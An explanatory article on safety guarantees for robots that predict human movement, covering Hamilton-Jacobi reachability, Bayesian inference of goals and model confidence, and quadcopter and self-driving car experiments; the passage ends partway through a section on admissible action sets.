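# Safety analysis of robots whose models of people adapt online: robust control combined with inference of human intent

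## How a robot predicts a person and checks that a motion is safe

A robot that works near people has to predict where they will go, usually with a mathematical model of how people choose their movements. Many robots revise that model as they operate. For example, a delivery robot that sees a pedestrian drift towards a doorway raises its estimate of the probability that the doorway is the pedestrian's goal, and plans its next few seconds of motion accordingly. The safety analysis of such robots draws on both control theory and machine learning. Its central problem is to guarantee that a robot will not hit anyone, even though each new observation changes the model it uses to predict people's movements.

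Safety analysis of these robots combines two older lines of work, robust control and inference of human intent. Robust control designs controllers that can handle any disturbance within a stated bound. Its tool for safety questions is reachability analysis, which computes the states a moving system can reach. The mathematics dates from the 1950s, when Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming for optimal control and Rufus Isaacs did the same for games of pursuit and evasion. Inference of human intent, which has roots in econometrics and mathematical psychology, treats a person as pursuing a goal and estimates that goal from the person's movements. Bajcsy's Berkeley doctoral dissertation, *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), joined the two by treating the robot's learning algorithm as a dynamical system driven by human behaviour.

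### A robot crossing a room

Take a small wheeled robot that has to cross a room in which a person is walking. Control engineers describe each of them with a state (the numbers that fix its situation at one moment), an action, and a dynamics equation that turns the two into motion. The simplest useful model of the person has a position as its state, $x_H = (h_x, h_y)$, and a heading angle $u_H$ as its action. At walking speed $v$ the dynamics are

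$$\dot h_x = v\cos u_H, \qquad \dot h_y = v\sin u_H .$$

The dot means rate of change. A computer usually works in short time steps of length $\Delta t$, and in each step the person moves a distance $v\,\Delta t$ in the direction $u_H$.

The robot's state includes a third number, its heading $\phi$, because the robot cannot slide sideways. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) describes the robot by its position and heading, and uses speed and turning rate as its actions. In Bajcsy's later version of the same example, the robot drives at up to 0.6 m/s and turns at up to 1.1 radians (about 63 degrees) per second.

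This model of a walking person is deliberately crude, because each variable added to the state increases the computation needed to check safety. The walker changes direction instantly, moves at a constant speed and does not react to the robot. The model also assumes that the robot senses both positions perfectly.

### Everything the person could do

The most cautious prediction is the worst-case forward reachable set: all the states that the person can be in at a later time $T$, starting from where they are now, under any sequence of actions whatever. For the walker it is a disc of radius $vT$ around the present position. A straight path ends on the rim, and a path that turns or doubles back ends somewhere inside. Nothing about the person's habits or destination goes into it, only a speed. At 1 m/s, which Bajcsy uses for a leisurely walk, the disc grows like this:

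| Time ahead | Radius | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 1 m | 3.1 m² |
| 2 s | 2 m | 12.6 m² |
| 3 s | 3 m | 28.3 m² |
| 4 s | 4 m | 50.3 m² |

The flying area in Bajcsy's quadcopter example is a square 3.66 m on a side. If the person starts in the middle, the disc of positions they could reach covers about 88% of the floor after two seconds and all of it after 2.6 seconds. A person who starts in a corner could reach any point in the square within 5.2 seconds.

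A path that never touches the growing disc is provably safe around any walker who does not exceed the assumed speed, whatever they want and however erratically they behave. But in a room of this size, no plan longer than a few seconds can pass this test, so a robot required to pass it would have to stay out of the room.

### What the person will probably do

People crossing a room are usually walking to a door, table or chair, and a robot that knows where these are can list them as hypotheses about the person's goal. In general, a hypothesis $\theta$ is one possible value of what the robot does not know about the person. The belief $b(\theta)$ is the probability that the robot currently assigns to $\theta$.

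To connect goals with movements the robot needs a likelihood, the probability of each action if a given goal is the true one. A common choice is the noisily rational model, in which the person usually, but not always, picks actions that serve the goal:

$$P(u_H \mid x_H;\theta) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(x_H,u_H;\theta)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{\beta Q(x_H,u';\theta)}} .$$

Here $Q$ scores an action by how well it serves the goal. For the walker, Bajcsy sets $Q$ to minus the sum of the next step's length and the distance then left to the goal, so shorter routes score higher. Suppose the goal is 3 m away, the next step is 1 m long, and the person can go towards the goal, left, right or away from it. The scores are −3, −4.16, −4.16 and −5. The parameter $\beta$, the model confidence, controls how strongly the model favours the best action. With $\beta = 1$, the model gives about 57% to the step towards the goal,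 18% to each sideways step and 8% to the step away. At $\beta = 0$ all four steps are equally likely, and at very high values the step towards the goal gets almost all the probability.

Bansal and colleagues use an even simpler model, a bell curve over the person's possible headings. It is centered on the direction of the goal and has a standard deviation of $\pi/4$, or 45 degrees.

When the robot observes an action it revises its belief with Bayes' rule:

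$$b^{+}(\theta) = \frac{P(u_H\mid x_H;\theta)\,b(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(u_H\mid x_H;\theta')\,b(\theta')} .$$

Say there are two goals, $g_1$ at 45 degrees to the left of the person's midline and $g_2$ at 45 degrees to the right, and the robot starts at 50% for each. The person sets off 22.5 degrees to the left. That heading misses $g_1$ by half a standard deviation and $g_2$ by one and a half, so the bell curve gives densities of 0.448 and 0.165. The new belief in $g_1$ is

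$$\frac{0.448\times 0.5}{0.448\times 0.5 + 0.165\times 0.5} \approx 0.73 .$$

The same update becomes an addition if one works with log-odds, $L = \ln\big(b(g_1)/b(g_2)\big)$. Dividing Bayes' rule for $g_1$ by Bayes' rule for $g_2$ cancels the denominators, and taking logarithms leaves

$$L^{+} = L + \ln\frac{P(u_H\mid x_H;g_1)}{P(u_H\mid x_H;g_2)} .$$

The added term is the log-likelihood ratio, the weight of evidence in one observation. In the example it is exactly 1. A log-odds of 0 is a belief of 50%, 1 is 73%, 2 is 88% and 3 is 95%, so if the person keeps walking at the same angle to both goals, three observations raise the robot's belief from 50% to 95%. In a real room the angles change as the person walks, so the evidence per step changes too. A robot that wrongly starts with a belief of only 10% in $g_1$ has a log-odds of −2.2 and needs five such observations to pass 90%. A bad prior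 therefore delays the correct inference, but enough evidence overcomes it.

Roboticists call a model misspecified when no available hypothesis describes what the person is doing. More observations do not correct this problem. For two bell curves of equal width, the evidence from each observation is proportional to how far the person's heading lies from the midline between the goals. A person who walks exactly between the goals provides no evidence, so the belief stays at 50% even though neither goal describes them. The error is worse when someone heads 45 degrees past $g_1$, to a door that is not on the list. Walking straight at $g_1$ adds 2 to the log-odds with each observation, but walking toward the unlisted door adds 4, and a single observation raises the belief in $g_1$ from 50% to 98%. This happens because Bayes' rule compares only the listed hypotheses with one another, and the person's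 heading fits $g_2$ much worse than $g_1$.

The robot uses its belief to compute a map of the person's probable positions. It steps the dynamics forward, weighting each action by its likelihood under each goal and each goal by its probability under the belief. It then plans a path that avoids every position whose probability exceeds a threshold, 1% in several of Bajcsy's examples. If the threshold is zero and $\beta$ is finite, the avoided region is the worst-case disc again, because the noisily rational model never rules an action out completely. The robot gains room over the disc only by trusting the probabilities, which can be badly wrong. In one of Bajcsy's demonstrations, a quadcopter with a fixed, high $\beta$ made "confidently inaccurate" predictions, and its plan ended in a collision.

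### Working backwards from a collision

Both kinds of prediction describe only the person, but whether a situation is dangerous depends just as much on what the robot can still do about it. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability accounts for both in one calculation. It combines the person's state and the robot's state into a single state $x$, with joint dynamics $\dot x = f(x,u_R,u_H)$, and starts from the outcome to avoid.

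That outcome is the failure set, for instance all states in which the robot and the person are within half a metre of each other. A function $\ell(x)$ measures how far a state $x$ is from failure. It is positive outside the set, zero on its boundary and negative inside. The usual choice is the signed distance to the boundary. In the room, $\ell(x)$ can be the gap between the two bodies minus 0.5 m.

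The value function $V(x,t)$ extends this measure from the present moment to the rest of the time horizon. It is the smallest margin that will occur between now and the end time $T$, if the robot acts as well as it can and the person acts as badly as possible. *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) gives the compact form, in which the person takes the part of the disturbance:

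$$V(x,t) = \inf_{u_H(\cdot)}\ \sup_{u_R(\cdot)}\ \min_{s\in[t,T]} \ell(x(s)) .$$

The innermost minimum takes the smallest value of $\ell$ over time, so a collision after two seconds counts even if the robot and the person are far apart again after four. The robot maximises because a larger $\ell$ means more room, and the person minimises, as if trying to cause a collision. When the set is a parking space that the robot wants to reach, the robot minimises and its opponent maximises, because a smaller $\ell$ means the robot is closer to the space.

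The states with $V(x,t)\le 0$ form the backward reachable tube, where the robot cannot guarantee that it will avoid a collision within the horizon. From any state outside the tube, the robot can respond to the person in a way that avoids a collision for the whole horizon, provided that the assumed dynamics and limits on both parties' actions are correct.

Nobody computes this by trying out all possible futures. Dynamic programming starts at the end of the horizon, where the value is simply $\ell$, and works back one step at a time:

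$$V_k(x) = \min\Big\{\ell(x),\ \max_{u_R}\min_{u_H} V_{k+1}\big(f_\Delta(x,u_R,u_H)\big)\Big\}, \qquad V_N(x)=\ell(x),$$

where $f_\Delta$ moves the joint state forward by one step. This is the discrete Isaacs equation for an avoidance problem.

A corridor gives a simple example. The robot has its back to the person and can drive away at up to 0.6 m/s, while the person can follow at up to 1 m/s. Only the gap $d$ between them matters, and a gap of 0.5 m or less counts as contact. At the end of the horizon, $V = d - 0.5$. One second earlier, the robot's best action adds 0.6 m to the gap and the person's worst action removes 1 m, so $V = d - 0.9$. Each further second back subtracts another 0.4 m, so with four seconds to go, $V = d - 2.1$ and the tube consists of all gaps up to 2.1 m.

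Compare a robot that wants to stand still for those four seconds. If it checks that plan against the person's disc, it has to be 4.5 m away. With the tube it may stand still at 2.2 m, since it has to drive off only if the person actually comes. The ability to respond is worth more than two metres of corridor here. (The guarantee covers four seconds and no more: this person is faster than the robot, and the tube keeps growing as the horizon lengthens.)

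In continuous time the backward recursion becomes a partial differential equation with an extra condition, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality:

$$\min\Big\{\ell(x)-V(x,t),\ \ \frac{\partial V}{\partial t}+\max_{u_R}\min_{u_H}\nabla_x V\cdot f(x,u_R,u_H)\Big\}=0, \qquad V(x,T)=\ell(x).$$

The second term balances the change of the value over time against the change that the two players can force by moving, which in the corridor are +0.4 and −0.4 per second. The first term keeps the value from rising above the present margin. The order of the maximum and the minimum means that the person chooses after seeing the robot's action at that instant, which is a small advantage, but cannot foresee what the robot will do later. Bajcsy points out that the analysis would be far more pessimistic if the robot committed to its whole sequence of actions in advance and the person then picked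 the most harmful reply.

The forward reachable set comes out of the same machinery, run forwards from the person's present position with only the person acting:

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \tau}+\max_{u_H}\nabla_x V\cdot f_H(x_H,u_H)=0 .$$

The maximum is reached at the heading that moves the edge of the set outward fastest. If the person starts within a small circle of radius $r$, the solution is $V = \lVert x_H - x_H^0\rVert - r - v\tau$. It is negative exactly inside a disc of radius $r + v\tau$, which is the disc from the earlier table with its radius increased by $r$.

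The value function also gives the robot an emergency manoeuvre, the action that attains the maximum. Any planner, even an unverified neural network, can control the robot while the state is outside the tube. At the edge, a safety filter takes over and applies the emergency manoeuvre. In *Deception Game*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) solve a version with two sets, a destination to reach and a failure set to avoid, so a robot cannot satisfy the analysis by fleeing for ever.

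How cautious the analysis is depends on the admissible action set, the actions over which the person's minimum is taken. If the set includes every physically possible action, the analysis assumes the person is always trying to cause a collision. Bajcsy considers that assumption sensible for wind acting on an aircraft but often too pessimistic for people, who rarely try to get hit. Removing actions from the set shrinks the tube, but it also removes the protection against anyone who takes one of those actions.

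### Why the computation stops at about five dimensions

For most systems the equation has no closed-form solution, so a computer has to store the value on a grid that covers the state space. With 100 grid points along each axis, a two-dimensional problem has 10,000 points and a three-dimensional one has a million. A five-dimensional problem has ten billion points, which at eight bytes each take up 80 gigabytes for a single moment in time. Six dimensions take 8 terabytes and seven take 800. Halving the resolution to 50 points per axis reduces this to 125 gigabytes for six dimensions and about 6 terabytes for seven, but makes the tube less precise. The computer also has to solve the contest between robot and person at every grid point for every time step.

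The 2017 tutorial *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* says this exponential growth makes direct use of the method intractable in most cases, and *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) still cites it as the reason the classical method is limited to low-dimensional systems. Hu and colleagues put the traditional limit at five continuous state variables. Based on the arithmetic above, six or seven might be feasible on a coarse grid, but this is unlikely to work on a robot that has to recompute anything while it drives.

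One person and one robot already reach the limit of five dimensions, because the walker has two state variables and the wheeled robot has three. Engineers reduce the number of dimensions by tracking only relative positions, or by splitting a system into parts that do not affect each other. They also replace the grid with an approximation that scales to many more dimensions, such as a neural network trained to satisfy the equation. A trained network can be wrong in places, though, so its errors need their own bound. Some recent work uses conformal prediction for this, a statistical method that bounds error rates from sample data.

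### A proof for a model that keeps changing

Using the belief to choose the admissible action set seems like a natural way to combine the two approaches. The robot infers what the person intends, drops the actions that do not fit, and computes the tube for the rest. This tube is smaller than the worst-case one, and the robot can still prove that its motion is safe.

The proof holds only for the model that the robot had when it did the computation. In the corridor example, the robot might infer that the person is pottering about at a desk and will approach at no more than 0.2 m/s. It can retreat faster than that, so the tube shrinks to the contact distance and every gap above 0.5 m counts as safe. The robot settles 1 m from the person, who then gets up and walks towards it. After a few observations, the belief shifts, the robot puts fast walking back into the admissible set, and the new four-second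 tube reaches out to 2.1 m. The robot is already more than a metre inside it. If the person keeps coming, contact follows after 1.25 seconds even if the robot retreats at full speed. Both computations are correct for the models they used, but the first did not account for the possibility that the robot's model would change.

According to Hu and colleagues, every provably safe scheme for human-robot interaction up to 2023 treated the model of the person as fixed over the whole horizon of the analysis. A car that currently predicts another driver will stay in lane computes its safe actions as though that driver will always stay in lane. Fixing the model can also make a robot too careful. If the robot is unsure which of two goals a person has, it guards against both for the full horizon, even though the person's next few steps will probably show which one it is and leave the robot time to react.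 In the two-goal example above, three observations were enough to show this.

The robot updates its belief about the person's goal by applying Bayes' rule to what the person does. Bayes' rule is an exact equation, like the one for the person's position, so the belief can be added to the state alongside the variables describing the person and the robot, and the update rule can be added to the dynamics. The backward computation then covers changes in the robot's belief as well as physical movement. With two possible goals, the belief adds one number to the state, which grows from five dimensions to six in the example of the person and the robot in the room.

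## A quadcopter that measures how well its model fits the person

Before robotics researchers put the robot's belief into the state, some tried a simpler precaution, in which the robot keeps its model of the person but checks at each step how well the model predicts what the person does. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) built such a check for a small quadcopter that crosses a room where someone is walking, in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*. The robot estimates the model confidence β from the person's motion. Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) published a longer journal version, *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance*, and Bajcsy based the third chapter of her dissertation on the two papers.

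The room is the 3.66 m square from the previous section. The quadcopter flies at up to 0.25 m/s along each axis, while the person walks at about 1 m/s or stands still. A collision occurs when the quadcopter enters a square of side 0.3 m around the person, at any height. As before, the modelled person does not react to the quadcopter, so the quadcopter alone has to avoid collisions.

Fisac and colleagues interpret β as a measure of how good the robot's model of the person is, whereas cognitive scientists usually interpret it as a measure of how rational the person is. Their standard example is a person who walks around spilled coffee. The detour is sensible, but a robot model that leaves out the spill cannot account for it, because the straight path would have served the assumed goal better.

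### Estimating β from a few steps

The noisily rational model makes the probability of an action proportional to $e^{\beta Q(x_H,u_H;\theta)}$. With the goal $\theta$ fixed, the model gives the probability of an observed action under each candidate value of β, and the robot applies Bayes' rule to β instead of the goal:

$$b^{+}(\beta) \propto P(u_H\mid x_H;\beta,\theta)\,b(\beta) .$$

The list of candidate values must be short because the robot repeats the update with every observation. Fisac and colleagues used about ten values of β, spaced on a logarithmic scale, and Bajcsy reports that five are enough.

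The walker from the earlier example can step towards the goal, left, right or away from it. The example ignores the slight changes in the scores of these steps as the goal gets nearer. The robot considers three values of β, 0.05, 1 and 10, and initially treats them as equally likely. Under these values, the probability of a step towards the goal is 26%, 57% and almost 100%, and the probability of a step left is 25%, 18% and 0.0009%. The walker takes three steps towards the goal, reaches the spill and steps left.

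| | Belief in β = 0.05 | Belief in β = 1 | Belief in β = 10 | Next step towards the goal | Next step to the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 61% | 14% |
| After three steps towards the goal | 1.5% | 15% | 83% | 92% | 3% |
| After the sidestep | 12% | 88% | 0.02% | 53% | 19% |

One sidestep eliminates β = 10, and the predictions immediately spread out. A robot with β fixed at 10 would still assign a step to the left a probability of 0.0009%, even right after observing one.

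The reaction is much slower if the person has behaved predictably for a long time. After twenty steps towards the goal, the belief in β = 10 is so strong that a single sidestep only reduces it to 81%. Bajcsy therefore lets old evidence fade. Between observations, the robot assumes that β has a small probability $\varepsilon$ of having changed to a fresh value drawn from the initial belief $b^0$:

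$$b(\beta) = (1-\varepsilon)\,b^{+}(\beta) + \varepsilon\,b^{0}(\beta) .$$

With $\varepsilon$ = 10%, the sidestep after twenty predictable steps cuts the belief in β = 10 to 0.03%. (Two passages in the dissertation describe β as rising when the model fails. By Bajcsy's own definition it falls.)

The robot can also hold a joint belief over β and several goals. This helps when the person heads for an unlisted door, because the robot can attribute motion that fits none of the listed goals to a low β.

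### From a prediction to a certificate

The quadcopter maps the person's probable positions as before, but now averages its predictions over the possible values of β, weighted by its belief in each. The quadcopter's own position is also uncertain, because the planner treats it as a point that can change velocity instantly, while the real machine has inertia and drifts in the wind.

Fisac and colleagues handle this error with FaSTrack, an earlier method based on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. Before the flight, FaSTrack computes how far the quadcopter can stray from any path the planner might choose, in any wind up to a stated limit. It produces a box $\mathcal{E}$ around the planned position and a controller that keeps the quadcopter inside it. The full flight model has six state variables, usually too many for a grid to handle. But because the three spatial directions do not affect each other,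 the computation splits into three problems with two variables each.

The planner combines the two uncertainties at every moment of a candidate path. If the plan puts the quadcopter at $x_R$, a collision is possible only when the person stands inside a rectangle around that point, $\mathcal{H}_{\mathcal{E}}(x_R)$, with sides of $0.3+\mathcal{E}_x$ and $0.3+\mathcal{E}_y$ metres. The planner adds up the predicted probability that the person is inside this rectangle and rejects the point if the total exceeds a threshold, which Fisac and colleagues set at 1%. Their Proposition 1 states that the collision probability at that moment is at most this total.

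A whole path is harder. An exact answer would require the probability of every route the person could take, and the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of time steps. Treating the moments as independent is too pessimistic, since a person who is out of the way now will probably still be out of the way a tenth of a second later. The planner uses the single riskiest moment instead:

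$$P_{\text{coll}} \approx \max_{\tau}\, P\big(x_H^{\tau}\in\mathcal{H}_{\mathcal{E}}(x_R^{\tau})\big) .$$

Suppose a path has ten moments with a risk of 0.9% each. The planner estimates the risk of the whole path at 0.9% and accepts the path. If the ten risks were independent, the total would be 8.6%. The true risk is usually between these two figures. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation tends to underestimate risk, and they rely on the robot to replan when the risk rises.

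The certificate therefore guarantees only that the probability of a collision at each moment of the plan is at most 1%, provided that the wind and the quadcopter's dynamics stay within their limits and the person's position follows the predicted distribution. This is a narrower guarantee than the phrase "probabilistically safe" suggests, and it does not bound the risk of the whole flight. Fisac and colleagues wrote of a guarantee that the trajectories are collision-free "with arbitrarily high probability", whereas Fridovich-Keil and colleagues later made the more modest claim that they are collision-free "to a good approximation".

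### Recorded walks and a real flight

To test the method, Fisac and colleagues asked 16 people to walk through three set-ups in a motion-capture room, which gave 48 recorded walks. They then replayed each walk in a simulation while a quadcopter flew to its goal. They tested three versions of the robot on each walk, one with β fixed at 0.05, one with β fixed at 10 and one that inferred β. They measured safety by the robot's smallest distance to the person and efficiency by its travel time.

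| Set-up | Smallest distance to the person | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Straight walk to a goal the robot knows | Similar for all three | Similar for all three |
| The same walk, with a spill the robot does not know about | Larger with inferred β than with either fixed value | Shorter with inferred β than with either fixed value |
| Walk to two known goals, then to an unknown one | Similar for all three | Several seconds shorter with inferred β |

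The paper presents these results as box plots without stating medians, so "several seconds" is the most exact figure in the text. The results still favour inference, because the robot that inferred β never did clearly worse and did better whenever the model was incomplete. Surprisingly, in the spill set-up, the robot with β fixed at 0.05, which should be the cautious one, came closer to people than the robot that inferred β. The test is also limited because it replayed recorded walks, and the people in the recordings had no quadcopter to react to.

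Fisac and colleagues also flew a real quadcopter, a Crazyflie 2.0, around a person, but they give no distances or times for these flights. Bajcsy's illustrations of the journal version show two runs side by side. In one, the quadcopter kept β fixed at 20 and had the collision mentioned earlier. In the other, it inferred β and avoided a pedestrian who turned unexpectedly. These flights show that the method runs fast enough on a real system, but not how often it fails.

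Bajcsy's dissertation extends the method to several robots and people in a framework called SCAFFOLD. The robots plan in a fixed order of priority, and each stays within its own tracking-error box. In a hardware demonstration with two quadcopters and two people, the people walked around each other, which the model did not predict. The predictions widened, and one robot waited until the people had passed. A simulation included five robots and ten people. Bajcsy and colleagues later also applied model confidence to drivers who react to the robot.

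### One computation for every value of β

The quadcopter predicts probabilities, which it has to recompute whenever β changes. A forward reachable set would give a firmer boundary, but re-solving the Hamilton-Jacobi equation after each observation is too slow. In *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online*, Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal (2022) solve the equation once for all values of β, before the robot starts.

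They add β to the state as a variable that never changes:

$$\dot x_H = f_H(x_H,u_H), \qquad \dot\beta = 0 .$$

The value function then takes β as one of its inputs. When the robot revises β, it evaluates the stored function at the new value to get the matching reachable set. The extra input would make a grid much larger, so Borquez and colleagues represent the function with DeepReach, a neural network trained to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. For a pursuit problem with three state variables and one such parameter, training took an hour and a quarter on one graphics card.

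The pedestrian example uses a bell-shaped distribution of headings centered on the direction of the goal, with a variance of 1/β. The admissible action set is the range of headings that contains 95% of the probability. At β = 16, this range extends a little under 30 degrees to either side of the goal, so the reachable set is a narrow wedge. As β approaches zero, the range grows to 171 degrees to either side, and the reachable set becomes nearly the whole worst-case disc. The calculation has five dimensions: two for the person's position, two for the position where the prediction starts, and one for β. In a simulation, the pedestrian turned to avoid an obstacle that the robot did not know about. The robot's confidence fell, the reachable set expanded, and the robot swerved around both the person and the obstacle.

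*Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) applied the same idea to cars. Its predictor is Trajectron++, a neural network that forecasts how road users will move. A low β widens the range of steering and acceleration that the analysis allows the other driver. The problem has 14 dimensions, but looking up the stored function to check for a collision took 0.0037 seconds on average.

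They tested it in simulation on two unusual scenes built from recorded traffic. In one, a driver starts a U-turn from the right-hand lane while the robot car approaches at 21 m/s. With inferred confidence, the robot car detected the danger 52 m before the stop line and stopped at the line, braking at 4.2 m/s². Without it, the car detected the danger only 10 m before the line, braked at its maximum of 10 m/s² and still collided. In the other scene, a driver ran a stop sign. The detection distances were 48 m with inferred confidence and 6 m without it, and the robot car again avoided the crash only with inferred confidence.

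These contrasts are strong, but Nakamura and Bansal tuned the lowest permitted β by hand on the same two scenes. The permitted range of controls is also narrow, covering the central 7.5% of the predicted distribution at full confidence and only about 41% of the original distribution at the lowest β. A driver who behaves exactly as Trajectron++ predicts will therefore often choose a control outside that range. However, in the analysis the driver can hold the most extreme permitted control for all three seconds, which restores some of the margin.

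Borquez and colleagues say that they give no formal safety guarantee for the learned sets. Each stored set is also computed with $\dot\beta = 0$, which holds the robot's confidence at its present value for the whole horizon. The lookup lets the robot switch quickly from one fixed model to another when its confidence changes, but the sets don't account for that change in advance.

### Faster prediction on a graphics processor

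The probabilistic approach has become faster too. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* that earlier robots of this kind dealt with two people at most and had to move slowly because prediction took so long. The robots spent most of that time working through every position the person might occupy.

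Lu and colleagues replace the exhaustive calculation with 8,192 simulated walkers, called particles. Each particle gets one value of β and one goal, both sampled from the robot's current belief, and its action at every step is sampled from the noisily rational model. The particles are independent, so a graphics processor can move them all at once. Counting the particles in each grid cell gives the map of probable positions.

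For one person, ten goals, five values of β and ten time steps, they measured these times on a desktop computer:

| Implementation | Time per prediction |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Python on the main processor | 2.493 s |
| Compiled code on the main processor | 0.229 s |
| Compiled code on the graphics processor | 0.008 s |

The last figure corresponds to about 125 predictions per second. The 300-fold speed-up that Lu and colleagues report is relative to ordinary Python. The graphics processor is about 29 times faster than compiled code on the main processor.

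They tested the predictor on a Quanser QBot, a wheeled robot, in a 9.6 by 5.4 m room. A separate desktop computer ran the predictions. With five people and 21 possible goals, it produced 11 predictions per second and the robot averaged 0.7 m/s. With two people, eight goals and a different planner, it produced 45 predictions per second and the robot reached 1.1 m/s. A fixed camera tracked the people 30 times per second. Because the predictor was already faster than the camera in the two-person test, more speed would allow longer forecasts or more people but would not provide evidence about β any sooner.

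This system has weaker safety margins than the quadcopter. Its planner heavily penalizes positions where the collision probability reaches 10%, ten times the quadcopter's threshold, and it does not use a tracking-error bound. The predictions also filled so much of the room that the robot became too cautious. Lu and colleagues therefore gave fast movement almost no probability whenever the camera classified a person as standing still. This gives the robot more space to move, but it removes protection against someone who suddenly starts moving. The experiments included near-misses, which Lu and colleagues attribute to tracking errors and to mismatches between the model and the people. They suggest adding FaSTrack or a similar method.

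### When β falls too late

β can fall only after the person does something unexpected, and until then, behaviour that fits the model lets the robot plan paths closer to them. In the spill example without fading evidence, six steps towards the goal reduce the probability of a step to the left to 0.6%. This is below the 1% threshold, so the planner may use the space beside the person just as they reach the spill. With $\varepsilon$ = 10% the probability levels off at about 1.1%, just above the threshold, so whether the robot keeps clear depends on the designer's choice of $\varepsilon$. Bajcsy writes that a small $\varepsilon$ can make the response as fast as the designer likes, but this is hard to reconcile with her earlier statement that a larger $\varepsilon$ discounts old observations faster.

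A prompt update may still come too late for the quadcopter to get away. If the person turns and walks straight at it, the quadcopter has to move 0.15 m sideways to clear the 0.3 m square, which takes 0.6 seconds. In that time the gap shrinks by 0.45 m, even if the quadcopter also backs away at full speed. They must therefore be at least 0.6 m apart, centre to centre, when the quadcopter starts to move, and every tenth of a second of delay adds 0.1 m. A backward reachable tube would include this danger zone, but the quadcopter's planner checks only forward predictions, so nothing keeps it out of the zone while confidence is high. Later in the dissertation, Bajcsy uses reachability to work out how quickly a robot could possibly detect that its model is wrong.

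The certificate has a related weakness, because its 1% is calculated from the same model that a low β gives reason to doubt. Fisac and colleagues accept that any guarantee depends on its model. Bajcsy's partial defence is that the region the robot avoids expands towards the worst-case disc as β falls, though she adds that this is not a formal guarantee.

With a threshold of 1%, the region does not cover the whole disc. At β = 0.05 the four-direction walker moves almost at random, and no direction has a probability above 26%. The probability of four steps in a row in the same direction is then at most 0.5%, which is below the threshold, so the robot ignores the possibility that the person will end up four metres away. This may be why the supposedly cautious robot came so close to people in the spill set-up. A low β describes someone who wanders, but a person heading for a door the robot does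 not know about will walk straight to it.

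## A walking person with two possible goals

Borquez and colleagues kept the robot's confidence fixed within each prediction. Bansal and colleagues let the belief change during the prediction, for a ground robot that is unsure which of two goals a person is walking to. In their analysis, each action the person might take both moves the person and updates the robot's belief. *A Robust Control Framework for Human Motion Prediction* (Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) developed the predictor further and is the basis for the sixth chapter of Bajcsy's dissertation.

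This example uses the two-goal room from the first section. Goal $g_1$ is 45 degrees to the left of the person's midline, $g_2$ is 45 degrees to the right, and headings follow the same bell curve around each goal's direction (standard deviation 45 degrees). The person now walks at about 0.6 m/s. The calculations below treat the goals as far enough away that their directions stay the same as the person walks.

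### One state for the person and the belief

If $b$ is the belief in $g_1$, the belief in $g_2$ is $1-b$, and the joint state is

$$z = (h_x,\ h_y,\ b).$$

The person's position changes continuously, but Bayes' rule changes the belief in jumps, one for each observation. The Hamilton-Jacobi equation requires a rate of change for every variable, including the belief.

Bajcsy derives it by assuming that the robot makes one observation every $T$ seconds, at a moment that is equally likely to fall anywhere in that interval. The probability that the observation falls within a short time $\Delta t$ is then $\Delta t/T$. If it does, the belief becomes $b^{+}$, the result of Bayes' rule. If it does not, the belief changes only because the person's own intentions may have changed, at a rate $k(b)$. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

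$$b(t+\Delta t) = \frac{\Delta t}{T}\,b^{+} + \Big(1-\frac{\Delta t}{T}\Big)\big(b + k(b)\,\Delta t\big).$$

Now subtract $b$ from both sides, divide by $\Delta t$ and let $\Delta t$ shrink to zero. The term that contains $\Delta t^2$ vanishes, which leaves

$$\dot b = \gamma\,(b^{+}-b) + k(b), \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{T}.$$

The observation rate $\gamma$ sets how fast the belief moves towards $b^{+}$, the value given by Bayes' rule. At $\gamma = 0$ the robot observes nothing, so its belief stays fixed. As $\gamma$ approaches infinity, the update to $b^{+}$ becomes instantaneous.

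If the person has one fixed goal, $k$ is zero. For a person who may change goals, Bajcsy assumes that at each step they keep their goal with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise draw a new one from a known distribution $D$, which may give them the same goal again. This leads to

$$k(b) = (1-\alpha)\,(D_1 - b),$$

where $D_1$ is the probability of drawing $g_1$. The term pulls the belief back towards $D_1$, much as $\varepsilon$ made old evidence fade in the quadcopter's estimate of β.

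The full joint dynamics are

$$\dot h_x = v\cos u_H, \qquad \dot h_y = v\sin u_H, \qquad \dot b = \gamma\big(b^{+}(u_H)-b\big)+k(b).$$

The heading $u_H$ appears in all three equations, so when the person steps left, the joint state moves left in the room and towards certainty about $g_1$.

The smooth equation only approximates the real updates. In the first section, a person who kept walking 22.5 degrees to the left raised the belief from 50% to 95% in three observations. The smooth equation takes about as long as four observations to make the same change. The choice of $\gamma$ matters more. Bajcsy suggests that $T$ can be the interval at which a motion-capture system publishes its measurements, and the system in her experiment measured 200 times per second. At that rate, the same walk would bring the belief to 95% in 20 milliseconds. A realistic $\gamma$ would be much lower, because Bayes'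 rule in this form treats each heading as independent evidence, and headings measured a few milliseconds apart are not independent.

Bansal and colleagues also used their joint state to compute how long a robot needs to learn a person's goal. Later work has kept the joint state. For example, *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) uses one in a safety filter for a car that meets a pedestrian.

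### Sorting actions instead of weighing them

An exact prediction would give the probability of every combination of position and belief at every future moment. This is a stochastic reachability problem, and solving it takes a lot of computation. Bansal and colleagues replace it with a problem that takes less computation by using the probabilities only to sort actions into likely and unlikely.

At joint state $z$, the robot averages the two bell curves, weighted by its belief:

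$$p(u_H\mid z) = b\,p(u_H\mid x_H;g_1) + (1-b)\,p(u_H\mid x_H;g_2).$$

The admissible action set contains every heading whose density reaches the likelihood threshold δ:

$$\mathcal U(z) = \{u_H : p(u_H\mid z)\ge\delta\}.$$

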